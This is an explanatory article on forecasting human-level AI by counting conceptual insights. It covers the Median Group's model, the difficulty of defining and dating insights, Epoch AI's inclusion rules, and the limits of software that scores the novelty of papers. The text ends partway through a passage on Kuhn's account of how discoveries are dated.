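# Counting Insights to Forecast Human-Level AI: Definition, Data and Validity

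## What an insight count is and how it yields a forecast

Counting insights is a method of forecasting when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Much of the literature calls roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI). An insight is a conceptual or technical advance that lets AI systems do more with the same resources, though people disagree about exactly which advances count. The forecaster lists and dates the insights that AI research has produced so far, works out how fast new ones appear, and guesses how many are still missing. Dividing the number missing by the yearly rate gives a waiting time in years. The best-known list comes from the Median Group, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, which published it in 2018 with an interactive model and later revised the model.

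A more familiar way to get a date is to ask researchers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the participants who had also answered an earlier survey moved their collective date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Such a survey gives a date without the reasoning behind it. Another familiar way is to estimate when machines will match the computing power of the brain, or when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a comparable system. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, to a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median was 2050 (even odds of arrival before or after that year). An insight count leaves out hardware and treats ideas as the limiting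 factor.

### The AI terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, which Kenneth Forbus, in a chapter for the OECD, describes as large collections of simple computational units, loosely inspired by the neurons of the brain. A "deep" network has many layers of units. Developers train a network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They feed it examples, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. Training uses computing power, often called "compute", which people in the field measure by the number of arithmetic operations.

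Two network designs often come up in discussions of insights. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has memory cells that can retain something from early in a long sequence, such as the subject of a sentence, while the network processes the rest. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, takes in the whole sequence at once and learns which parts are relevant to which others. Most large language models use transformers. Both designs fit the definition of an insight because each let researchers get more out of existing hardware.

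### The Median Group's project

The Median Group began in 2018, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, the pseudonymous reviewer Larks (2019) lists the founders as Jessica Taylor, Bryce Hidysmith, Jack Gallagher, Ben Hoffman, Colleen McKenzie and Baeo Maltinsky, and puts the group's spending at about zero dollars in both 2018 and 2019.

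The group described its 2018 work as a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, with information on who discovered each one, and an interactive model built on the list. Users guessed what percentage of AI discoveries had already been made, and the model returned the time until all of them would be made. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* praised the list for starting in China's Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago. It proposed similar lists, weighted by importance, for research on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and for breakthroughs in engineering and the arts.

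*Revisiting the Insights model* followed in 2019. Larks credits it to Taylor and colleagues and calls it an improvement on the previous year's version. As he recalled it, the approach centred on a Pareto distribution for the number of insights that AGI requires, which leaves a real chance that the number is very large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the fullest later account in a review of forecasting models. It says the Median Group counted discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the data since 1945, so the Han-dynasty entries don't affect the rate. It also says users could either enter their own beliefs about the fraction of insights found or choose a Pareto distribution.

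These accounts differ on which insights the list covers. *More Insight Timelines* describes them as the insights that current AI required. A respondent in the discussion thread *what were the biggest discoveries innovations in ai and ml* described the same document as an attempt to list all conceptual breakthroughs in AI above a certain significance. Epoch AI writes of the fraction of *necessary* insights that researchers have achieved. A list of all significant breakthroughs will include some that human-level AI doesn't need, such as dead ends. Someone who guesses "half" should therefore know whether that means half of all significant AI discoveries or half of those on the path to AGI, which may be a much smaller group. The arithmetic only works if the list and the guess refer to the same group.

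Besides forecasting AGI from insights, the Median Group also considered hardware. Maltinsky and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of reaching AGI by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Larks explains the idea as simulating a group of people and setting them to work on the problem, and reports their finding that this was not a credible route in the near term.

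### Why count ideas at all

A forum post on the revision, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, quotes the model's page for its premise that progress in AI relies on accumulating insights, which are fundamental advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended". An AI system may solve harder problems than its predecessor because someone had a better idea or because someone paid for more computing. The definition was meant to separate these two causes, which a test score does not distinguish.

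The two causes do move at different speeds. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), the production of AI patents and publications doubles every ten years, while computing resources double roughly every two. Over a decade that is a factor of two against a factor of 32. (Publications are only a distant proxy for insights, since most papers contain none that would make a list like the Median Group's.)

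An older example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares gains from more computing with gains from better methods on a single task. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-generated computer programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected that a billion-dollar version would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than that because users had found better ways to apply existing models. These figures are now dated, but they illustrate the second kind of gain, which an insight count tries to record. Forethought's more recent *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same distinction, grouping network architectures, training methods, data and the software around a model as improvements that could raise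 performance on existing hardware.

The Median Group went further, arguing that computing power is expensive and finite, and that without a paradigm shift in computing itself, allocating that power carefully will not be enough to keep AI advancing. Separating ideas from hardware would be sensible even if this were false, but the forecast would fail. If today's methods could reach human level with enough computing power, the number of missing insights would be zero, and the waiting time would depend wholly on budgets and chip factories, which the model leaves out.

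Some people do believe something close to that, and they usually cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Larks summarises it as the claim that massive computing power and fairly general methods have historically beaten specialised systems designed by humans. Larks found this fairly persuasive but wondered whether Sutton had chosen his examples selectively. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* attributes the recent pace of AI to an unprecedented mobilisation of money, comparable to the Manhattan Project, and says progress would be slower without the investment. That last claim is a weaker objection to counting insights than it may look, because it concerns the speed of progress and leaves open whether new ideas are necessary. Investment also pays for researchers, who produce new ideas, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* treats their input as crucial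 in its own right. So the spending boom is at least as much a reason to doubt that insights will keep arriving at the old rate as to doubt that they matter.

Insight counts are also hard to interpret because ideas and hardware depend on each other. Forbus notes that research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s, but that until recently a lack of computing power and training data confined researchers to small networks. Some of the ideas were decades old before hardware made them useful. An insight count dates progress by when ideas appeared, so it can show steady progress in years when AI systems hardly improved, and no unusual progress in years when they improved a great deal. It can also be hard to separate ideas from hardware. One respondent in the thread on the biggest discoveries in AI named reverse-mode automatic differentiation and the use of graphics processors for general computing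 as the backbone of the current boom. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, an efficient way to calculate how each connection in a network contributes to its error, is an insight by any definition, while the use of graphics processors is an idea about where to find a great deal of cheap computing power.

The exercise still has some value. A commenter on the forum post about the revised model, who had not yet studied its predictions, ranked this type of work among the most valuable at the margin because it offers a legible model of an important quantity and some way to ground it in evidence. Legibility is an advantage over a survey answer because anyone who dislikes the result can find the step they disagree with.

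### From a list to a date in five steps

The procedure is short enough to run by hand. The numbers in this example are invented, and round for convenience.

1. **Define.** The forecaster decides what counts as an insight and how important one must be to enter the list. (The Median Group's yardstick was the LSTM.)
2. **List.** She goes through the history of the field and writes down every advance that qualifies, with its year. She ends up with 150.
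3. **Fit.** She plots the cumulative count, which is the number of listed insights up to and including each year, and reads off how steeply it rises. It rises by 2 insights a year.
4. **Guess the fraction found.** She supposes that researchers already have half of what human-level AI needs. The whole is then 150 ÷ 0.5 = 300 insights, and 150 are missing.
5. **Extrapolate.** At 2 a year, 150 missing insights take 75 more years. If her list ends in 2018, the forecast is 2093.

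The Median Group's model follows the same steps, but the fourth step can use a spread of guesses instead of a single number. The output is then the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by each year.

Only the listing and the fitting use the historical record, and both require judgement. Anyone can look up that the LSTM paper appeared in 1997, but whether a lesser-known training method from the same decade belongs on the list depends on how one chooses to define an insight. Fitting a line to the list is mechanical, but somebody has to decide that the line should be straight and in which year it should start. The extrapolation is simple division, and it assumes that the next 75 years will yield insights at the same rate as the past.

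The fraction found is purely a judgement, because the record contains only the insights that people have had and so provides no direct evidence of how many remain. It also affects the answer more than anything else in the example. If the forecaster had guessed two-thirds, 75 insights would be missing and the wait would fall to 37.5 years. With one-tenth, 1,350 would be missing and the wait would be 675 years. An error in the fitted rate has a smaller effect. If the true rate were 2.5 a year instead of 2, the wait would fall from 75 years to 60. Even with a careful dataset, the date in a forecast of this type has all the uncertainty of the guessed fraction.

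### A forecast from the outside

Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the parts of the problem, such as how developers would build the system and what they would need. Those who take the outside view set such detail aside and rely on the record of similar cases or on long trends. Epoch AI's review sorts explicit models of AI arrival this way. The insight model belongs under the outside view, and Cotra's report belongs under the inside view because it works from estimates of the computation required, the cost of hardware, the growth of spending and the improvement of algorithms.

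That classification is fair, though the model is closer to an inside view than some others in the review. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model, for example, treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates how likely the next one is to succeed. Someone could apply that method without knowing what a neural network is, but compiling the Median Group's list requires knowledge of the field. The model becomes an outside view when the forecaster extrapolates, because they don't specify which insights are missing and count the next one the same as any other.

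In Epoch AI's comparison, outside-view models gave much later dates than Cotra's model. Cotra's median was roughly 2050, Davidson's was after 2100, and the insight model's was after the year 3000. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the large share of probability that outside-view models place on arrival centuries from now. It suggests that this share most likely corresponds to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody yet foresees, which is the starting assumption of an insight count.

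Epoch AI also asked eight of its staff to weight five explicit models by how much they trusted each, with the weights adding up to one. On average, Cotra's model received 0.50, Davidson's 0.28 and the insight model 0.03. Two of the eight gave the insight model no weight, and one gave it 0.15. The panel was small, and Epoch AI warned against reading the weights as exact degrees of belief.

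## Deciding what counts as one insight

Defining an insight is the first of the five steps, and people who know the field disagree about the definition. In January 2020, Eli Tyre asked on the forum LessWrong about the biggest discoveries in AI. Respondents listed both theories and demonstrations of working systems. One named only automatic differentiation and graphics processors, and another proposed merging entries. The respondents were volunteers who could read one another's answers, so the thread is not a sample of expert opinion, but it works as a small natural experiment. Without a shared rule, people answering the same question produced lists that nobody could sensibly add up or compare.

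Published histories differ even more. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) lists ten entries. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* (April 2026 version) lists 529, from ancient automata to milestones projected for the future. A cumulative count built from one of these histories would have either ten points or several hundred, although neither is a forecasting dataset and many of the entries are events rather than ideas.

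### What kind of thing can be an entry

The definition quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* requires an insight to both advance understanding and increase capacity without more resources. Many advances meet only one of these requirements.

In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter's theoretical work explained why recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, fail to learn from items far back in the sequence. The error signal that guides training tends to fade as the algorithm passes it back through each step. This was a real advance in understanding, but no system performed better because of it until the LSTM largely solved the problem six years later. By contrast, FlashAttention, a 2022 piece of engineering, reorganises the transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. It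 produces the same results faster on the same hardware, but few people would call it a fundamental advance in understanding.

A compiler who insists on both halves gets a short list, mostly of methods. One reason to include theory as well is that human-level AI may depend on a theoretical idea that has yet to arrive, and a list without theory doesn't record how often such ideas appear. But including theory risks double counting. A theory usually proves its worth when a method uses it, and the list then has one entry for the theory that explains a problem and another for the method that solves it. Leaving out engineering keeps the list closer to the word "insight", but much of the practical improvement in AI comes from engineering, and whether an improvement was profound matters little to a forecast of when machines will reach a certain capacity.

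Datasets are harder to classify as insights. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009, and progress in image recognition a few years later depended on it. Its creators had the idea that researchers were short of data rather than clever algorithms. But labelled photographs can also be bought, and assembling more of them resembles buying a bigger computer.

Popular timelines include many demonstrations because people remember them. The World Economic Forum's timeline starts with Theseus, a robotic mouse from 1950 that learned its way through a maze. A striking demonstration can also change research by persuading others to put money and years into an approach they had dismissed. But a demonstration and the method behind it are usually a single advance, so a list that includes both counts it twice.

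### As significant as the LSTM

According to Epoch AI, the Median Group used the LSTM as its threshold for an insight. A known example like this is a better standard than a phrase like "major breakthrough" because two people can argue about the same comparison, though they would still have to agree on what to compare.

Citations are the easiest thing to count, but they depend heavily on the size of the field. The LSTM paper collected most of its citations long after it came out in 1997, once far more people were working on neural networks. Someone compiling a list in 2005 by citations might well have left the LSTM off. Any citation threshold also has to rise as the field grows. Epoch AI keeps a large database of AI models and marks some as notable, partly by citations. The July 2024 version of its *Epoch Database Guide* set the threshold at 1,000. Its current documentation, *Inclusion*, sets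 it at 5,000, while another Epoch AI page describing the same data gives 1,000. None of the 2024 and 2025 entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers the change. Readers can't easily tell when the threshold changed, even though the database is well documented by the standards of the field.

Measuring the size of the improvement at a fixed cost would fit the definition better, but the result depends on the task. The LSTM, for example, helped a great deal with speech and translation but hardly at all with chess. Another option is to count the later advances that build on an idea, but this favours older ideas because there has been more time to build on them.

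That leaves the judgement of people who know the field, and their judgement of the LSTM has shifted. When the Median Group made its list in 2018, LSTMs ran some of the best-known speech and translation systems, but transformers have since taken over. Someone who learned the field after 2020 may think of the LSTM as a superseded design and so set a lower bar than someone who learned it in 2016, even though both are applying the same written threshold. Requiring each entry to match a much larger example, such as deep learning as a whole, would leave too few entries to fit a rate to.

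### How far back, and needed for what

*More Insight Timelines* does not name the Han-dynasty entry in the Median Group's list. It is plausibly the method for solving simultaneous linear equations in *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese textbook of that period. Students now learn essentially the same method as Gaussian elimination. Other compilers start their lists at different points. AIRIC, a research centre at Milan's Politecnico, starts its *AI Timeline* with Blaise Pascal's mechanical calculator of 1642 and continues with Leibniz and Babbage.

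A list of insights could reasonably include general mathematics, since neural networks use linear algebra and training them takes calculus. If human-level AI requires mathematics that nobody has invented yet, a list restricted to AI research would leave it out. But mathematicians in Han China weren't trying to build AI, so the dates of their discoveries don't measure how quickly AI research produces ideas. It is also unclear how far back the list should go, since linear algebra needs arithmetic and arithmetic needs numerals.

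The Median Group's 1945 cut-off excludes older insights from the slope but not from the total. In the invented example of a list with 150 insights, a rate of 2 a year and a guess that half have been found, suppose 20 of the insights date from before 1945. If the compiler drops them and the forecaster still guesses half, the number of missing insights falls from 150 to 130 and the wait from 75 years to 65, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The forecaster could cancel the effect by lowering her guess to 46%, but hardly anyone guesses that precisely.

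The choice of relevance test matters in a similar way, and accounts of the Median Group's list disagree about which test it used. The forecast needs to count insights that are necessary for human-level AI, but nobody can apply that test yet because nobody knows what such a system will contain. The test is hard to apply even in hindsight. Leading language models no longer contain LSTM cells, so LSTMs, the Median Group's own yardstick, may be necessary for human-level AI only as a step toward something else.

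A compiler can check whether current AI needs an advance by taking a leading system and tracing its parts. But a list made this way changes whenever the leading system does. A list based on the best systems of 2018 would have more about recurrent networks and game-playing than one based on those of 2026, and advances that once seemed essential would disappear from the counts for earlier years as well as the present. Counting every advance that was useful when it appeared avoids this problem, but it also includes dead ends, such as techniques for the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s. Anyone who then guesses what fraction of insights has been found has to include future dead ends in the total.

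### One path counted three ways

Two compilers who agreed on everything discussed so far could still produce very different totals, because they also have to decide how finely to divide the history. The path from recurrent networks to current language models is a good test case because people mostly agree on its main events.

Recurrent networks date from the 1980s and LSTMs from 1997. In 2014 researchers built translation systems from two recurrent networks, an encoder that turned a sentence into numbers and a decoder that wrote the translation. Attention, published the same year, let the decoder look back at the input words that mattered for the next output word. The transformer of 2017 kept attention and dropped the recurrent part. Developers then began to pre-train transformers to predict the next word in large amounts of general text before adapting them to particular tasks. By 2020 a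 large enough model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Developers also trained models on people's judgements of their outputs and, more recently, on problems whose answers a program can check.

Each row of the table covers the same stretch of that history at three levels of detail.

| Coarse: 3 entries | Middle: 9 entries | Fine: 26 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | Recurrent networks (1980s) | Recurrent connections (1980s); a way to train them through time (1980s) |
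| | LSTM (1997) | Diagnosis of the fading error signal (1991); memory cell (1997); forget gate, which clears the cell (1999) |
| | Encoder and decoder (2014) | Words as learned lists of numbers (2003); recurrent language model (2010); encoder and decoder (2014) |
| The transformer | Attention (2014) | Attention from output to input (2014); attention within one sequence (2016) |
| | Transformer (2017) | Shortcuts past layers (2015); layer normalisation, which keeps values in a steady range (2016); no recurrence (2017); several attention calculations in parallel (2017); signals for word position (2017) |
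| Pre-training on general text | Pre-trained transformer (2018) | Vocabulary of word fragments (2015); pre-trained recurrent network (2015); pre-trained transformer (2018) |
| | Learning from the prompt (2020) | New tasks without further training (2019); examples in the prompt (2020); reasoning written out in steps (2022) |
| | Learning from human feedback (2017) | Rewards learned from human comparisons (2017); the same for text (2019); the same for following instructions (2022) |
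| | Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Training on a model's own correct solutions (2022); rewards for checkable answers (2024) |

Someone could easily make the fine list longer, but 3, 9 and 26 already differ widely. The papers contain many easily verified facts, but these support different counts and don't determine which differences should matter. One entry per paper is a clear rule, but it would merge three of the fine entries, which all come from the 2017 transformer paper, and count the encoder-decoder design twice, because two separate teams published it in 2014. One entry per date of discovery would separate the forget gate from the LSTM, although most people who say "LSTM" mean the version with the gate. Even the Median Group's yardstick could therefore be one insight or two. A compiler could also split ideas wherever researchers used one without the other. That would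 separate attention from the transformer, since researchers used attention with recurrent networks for three years beforehand, but it would also make the shortcuts past layers a separate entry, because they came from image recognition.

The same people can reasonably hold both the coarse and the fine view. *Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyses "three main paradigm shifts" in AI. The Commission's page on the report lists continuous AI progress among the most interesting observations from the research and refers readers to a timeline.

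Splitting all insights to the same level of detail may leave the forecast unchanged, because the total and the yearly rate grow in proportion. In the table, the share of entries from 2014 or later is two-thirds in the coarse count, 78% in the middle count and 73% in the fine one, so the shape of the curve barely depends on the level of detail. Uneven splitting can distort the forecast. A compiler who knows recent work well and older work only from textbooks might use the coarse entries before 2014 and the fine ones afterwards. She would have 20 entries, 19 of them recent, and a steeply rising curve. A historian with the opposite habits would have 9 entries, 2 of them recent, and would conclude that the field had stalled.

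The list and the guess may also use different units. People often think about what is missing in large units, for example "three more ideas as big as the transformer". The table covers about 38 years. At the coarse rate, three more ideas would take another 38 years. The fine rate gives a little over four years, but only because it is based on smaller ideas than the ones in the guess.

### Cases that strain the definition

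An insight must increase capacity without using more resources, but this requirement doesn't specify which resources must stay the same. Advances often use less of one resource, such as money, arithmetic operations, data or human labour, but more of another. Whether several famous advances count as insights therefore depends on which resources the person counting holds fixed.

Training on graphics processors is the clearest example. Timelines Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* calls the efficiency of graphics cards at speeding up learning algorithms a "discovery" and says it helped bring progress at lower financial cost. Measured per dollar, this is among the largest gains on any list, but it is no gain per arithmetic operation, since training the same network takes the same calculations on any chip. Counting operations seems to better fit the Median Group's purpose of separating ideas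 from computing power.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that looks for the same small patterns all over an image. It also used dropout, then a recent training technique, which switches off random units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Its designers trained it on two graphics cards with more than a million labelled images. AlexNet's main novelty was the evidence that a large network with enough data would beat methods that experts had designed by hand. That evidence redirected the field, but it largely shows what more resources can achieve. A compiler who lists AlexNet, dropout, graphics cards and ImageNet has four entries for one event, while one who lists only the convolutional network has none for 2012, the year from which many people date the current era.

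Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set for language models in 2020. The definition, read literally, excludes scaling laws because they describe the gains from using more resources. But they qualify indirectly, because a developer who can predict the results of a large training run from small ones wastes fewer large runs.

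Compute-optimal training, choosing the best balance between model size and data for a given computing budget, is a cleaner case. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text. The smaller model did better with about the same number of operations, though this still wouldn't count as an insight if data had to be held fixed too. The result also overturned advice in the 2020 paper, which had favoured putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. Whoever compiles the list then has to decide whether to keep the 2020 entry. Deleting ideas once better ones replace them would thin the early part of the record every few years, and that alone would make the field seem to be accelerating.

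DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search method that Go programs had used for about a decade. The combination is a better candidate for the list than the match, which was a demonstration that relied on a great deal of hardware. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a better candidate still. It learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips during play where the older version had used 48. That comes close to a clear pass, although AlphaGo Zero first had to play millions of training games against itself. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi. It added little if capacity means strength at one game, but it may deserve an entry more than AlphaGo does if capacity means the range of things that one method can learn.

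Learning from human feedback raises a different doubt about capacity. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. When OpenAI tested this on language models in 2022, raters preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of a model with 175 billion parameters that wasn't. The smaller model probably knew less, but it was better at doing what people asked. Whether learning from human feedback counts as an insight depends on whether the compiler measures capacity by usefulness or by knowledge.

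Reinforcement learning for reasoning became widely known with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Developers reward a model for reaching answers that a program can check, and the model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps first. This raises scores, but it also increases the computation used for each answer. A fair comparison would give the older model the same amount of computation, for instance by letting it answer many times and taking the most common answer. Researchers also dispute how much of the gain is new ability and how much is greater reliability on tasks the model could already sometimes do.

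### Two sets of inclusion rules

Two public datasets show how far written rules can settle what counts as one insight. One comes from AI Watch, a European Commission project that monitors AI. Its *AI History Timeline* presents selected important breakthroughs from 1950 to the present and invites the public to suggest improvements. The selection was "inspired by sources available online", and the compilers sorted the breakthroughs by domain, following an earlier report on how to define AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Selected AI Breakthroughs For The AI Watch Timeline* describes the underlying dataset similarly. Neither description gives a threshold for inclusion or a rule for dividing entries. That is fine for an overview, but a second team working from the same description could not tell whether it had made the same list.

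Epoch AI's rules are far more explicit. In Epoch AI's documentation, a model enters the database if reliable records of it exist, if it has a learning component, and if somebody actually trained it. It counts as notable if it also meets at least one of six conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
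- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- equivalent historical significance
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff

Under the rules, a benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the 3,731 models in one version of the database as notable.

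Two people working separately could apply most of these criteria and get similar results, but they would produce a list of trained models rather than insights. In its worked examples, Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine. It excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system, despite its historical significance, because the work describes no trained model. It also excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which examines how performance scales and does not attempt a record. A list of insights might well include both excluded works.

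The cost condition is even further from the Median Group's definition. It lets a model qualify as notable purely because it was expensive, whereas an insight count is meant to separate ideas from the effect of spending. Epoch mentions cost-efficiency only as an example of what staff might admit at their discretion. Among related models, Epoch prefers to keep the version that used the most computing power, which is sensible for studying trends in computing but odd for studying ideas. The historical significance condition does suit an insight count. It admits models that set no record at the time, and Epoch notes that many neural-network breakthroughs did worse than rival techniques when they appeared. An insight list that required immediate gains would leave those breakthroughs out.

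### A rule that two compilers could apply

The following rule is explicit, like Epoch's, but applies to ideas. Parts of it are arbitrary, and another compiler might reasonably choose differently, as long as she does so before she starts listing.

1. An entry is a technique or finding that another team could take from its published description and use. Datasets, chips, products and public matches do not qualify, but a new technique behind one of them can.
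2. The compiler must be able to cite a comparison in which a system using the advance does better at a named task than a system without it, for no more arithmetic operations. Operations for training and for the first million uses count together. The comparison may come years after the advance. Data and human labour may differ, and the compiler notes by how much.
3. Mathematics and statistics from outside AI do not qualify on their own. The first successful application of such a tool to a learning or reasoning machine can.
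4. The advance need not still be in use. The compiler marks the entries that leading systems contain on the day the list closes, so that a forecaster can use either the full list or the marked part and make her guess about the same group.
5. Each compiler separately places the advance on a scale with three fixed points. The transformer is well above the threshold, the LSTM with its forget gate is on it, and layer normalisation is below. The comparison is with the importance of each at its peak.
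6. An improvement to an earlier advance gets its own entry only if the improvement alone would reach the LSTM's level. Otherwise it goes into a note under the earlier entry. Later replacement never removes an entry.

This rule excludes graphics processors and AlexNet as a package, while dropout has to qualify by itself. Reinforcement learning for reasoning passes the comparison of operations, because a million longer answers take few operations compared with training a large model, though it might not pass with tens of billions of answers. Two careful people will still disagree about where some insights belong on the scale of importance. One may rate compute-optimal training as highly as the LSTM, while the other may treat it as a note under scaling laws. They should then keep both judgments and report a lower and an upper total, because a single number would hide the disagreement.

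## Compiling, dating and checking the list

A rule for accepting entries works only on advances someone has thought to consider, so the compiler also needs sources of candidates, each of which has its own gaps.

### Where the candidates come from

Textbooks explain each idea well enough for a compiler to apply the inclusion rule, but they cover only what teachers still find worth teaching. A textbook on neural networks will include the LSTM, but few of the engineering tricks that made training affordable and little from the past five years. Textbooks are also unreliable about origins. *On the History of Hellin's Law* recounts the statistician Stephen Stigler's half-joking law of 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Credit tends to go to prominent people, often long after the discovery, so a compiler who looks up the person a method is named after may find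 the date of a rediscovery.

Histories of the field record more failures, which makes them valuable here, but they favour people, institutions and money. They are more likely to cover a championship match than an improved way to set a network's starting weights. Milestone timelines have the same bias towards events, and their compilers borrow from one another. The Joint Research Centre drew on online sources for its AI Watch list, so when an advance appears both there and in one of those sources, the two listings aren't independent.

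Citation counts are biased towards tools and against foundational ideas. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a 1976 paper on measuring protein, which is still among the most cited in molecular biology because its method is useful and nothing has replaced it. It also describes what the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing it. Hardly anyone who trains a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network in whichever direction reduces its error, cites the mathematician who proposed the method in 1847.

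Experts can name ideas that have no famous paper, but they know their own subfield and working years best. They may also favour ideas that can displace a dominant one. In interviews by Li and colleagues, this ability distinguished a breakthrough, and novelty alone was not enough. A panel with that standard would probably nominate the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks, before an idea that opened up a new task.

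A compiler can now also use a language model to search thousands of papers and propose entries, including papers from obscure workshops that no historian covers. But the model was trained on the same textbooks and timelines, so it will tend to propose whatever people write about most. It may also propose entries based only on authors' own claims of originality.

### How well software recognises new ideas

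Measures of novelty existed before language models. Shibayama (2026) groups them into those based on new words, rare combinations of journals or references, and text unlike that of other papers, and includes direct judgement by AI as a recent addition. Such measures can fail. Li and colleagues point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers would look conventional on a measure of unusual journal combinations, because its seven references were all to mainstream logic and mathematics. In their analysis of 41 million papers, this kind of novelty was negatively correlated with disruption, or how far a paper draws later citations away from the works it cites. A filter for unusual combinations would therefore tend to miss ideas that replace older ones.

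Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The papers were published just after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Papers from year-end lists of breakthroughs scored higher on average, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising. But the highest-scoring papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed work, and for at least one model the correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average ratings was only 0.03. Perplexity might help shorten a reading list, but we can't use it to decide what belongs on an insight list. It is also awkward to use on older papers, since scoring the 1997 LSTM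 paper fairly would require a model trained only on text from before 1997.

The largest recent test was a competition in which 30 teams used software to try to predict how more than 41,000 experts would rate 37,480 recent papers for novelty (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research*). A team from Germany's Jülich Research Centre came closest, with a system that checks each paper's full text and references. Anajama gives no accuracy score, so it is hard to tell how close that was. An insight list also has a narrower target than the competition, which let experts count new datasets and discoveries as novel and took its papers from OpenAlex, a general catalogue of research, according to RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*.

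Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested systems that rate the novelty of papers. They used submissions from 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers rated novelty separately in those years. For each of two kinds of novelty, technical and empirical, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed, which should have made the test easy. A system's score was the chance that it ranked a random paper from the high group above a random one from the low group, so guessing would score 0.5. All but one of the systems scored between 0.42 and 0.62.

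The exception scored 0.89 on technical novelty, but its scores apparently reflected how good the abstract looked, with little regard to earlier work. The conference had accepted nearly all the high-rated papers and rejected nearly all the low-rated ones, and among accepted papers alone the system's scores had no significant correlation with the novelty ratings. The system also did just as well when Liu and Zhai replaced its summaries of related work with those for a different paper.

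Other results are also discouraging. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that language models consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. In *NovBench* (2026), models did better on papers that contribute a resource, such as a benchmark, than on papers that contribute a method, and an insight list needs mostly methods. Human reviewers also agree only modestly with each other, so a model can match them and still be a poor judge. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correlation was 0.41 between human reviewers and 0.42 between a language model and humans.

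For now, software can propose candidates, but people should decide which to accept. Most of these tools rate papers as they appear. Someone compiling older history already knows which ideas mattered, so they need the most help with the past few years, for which they lack hindsight.

### Which year to write down

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that many discoveries have no single date. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he took it for ordinary air with less than its usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then associated with burning. Antoine Lavoisier also took it for a form of ordinary air in 1775. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, though he explained it with a theory that chemists later abandoned.

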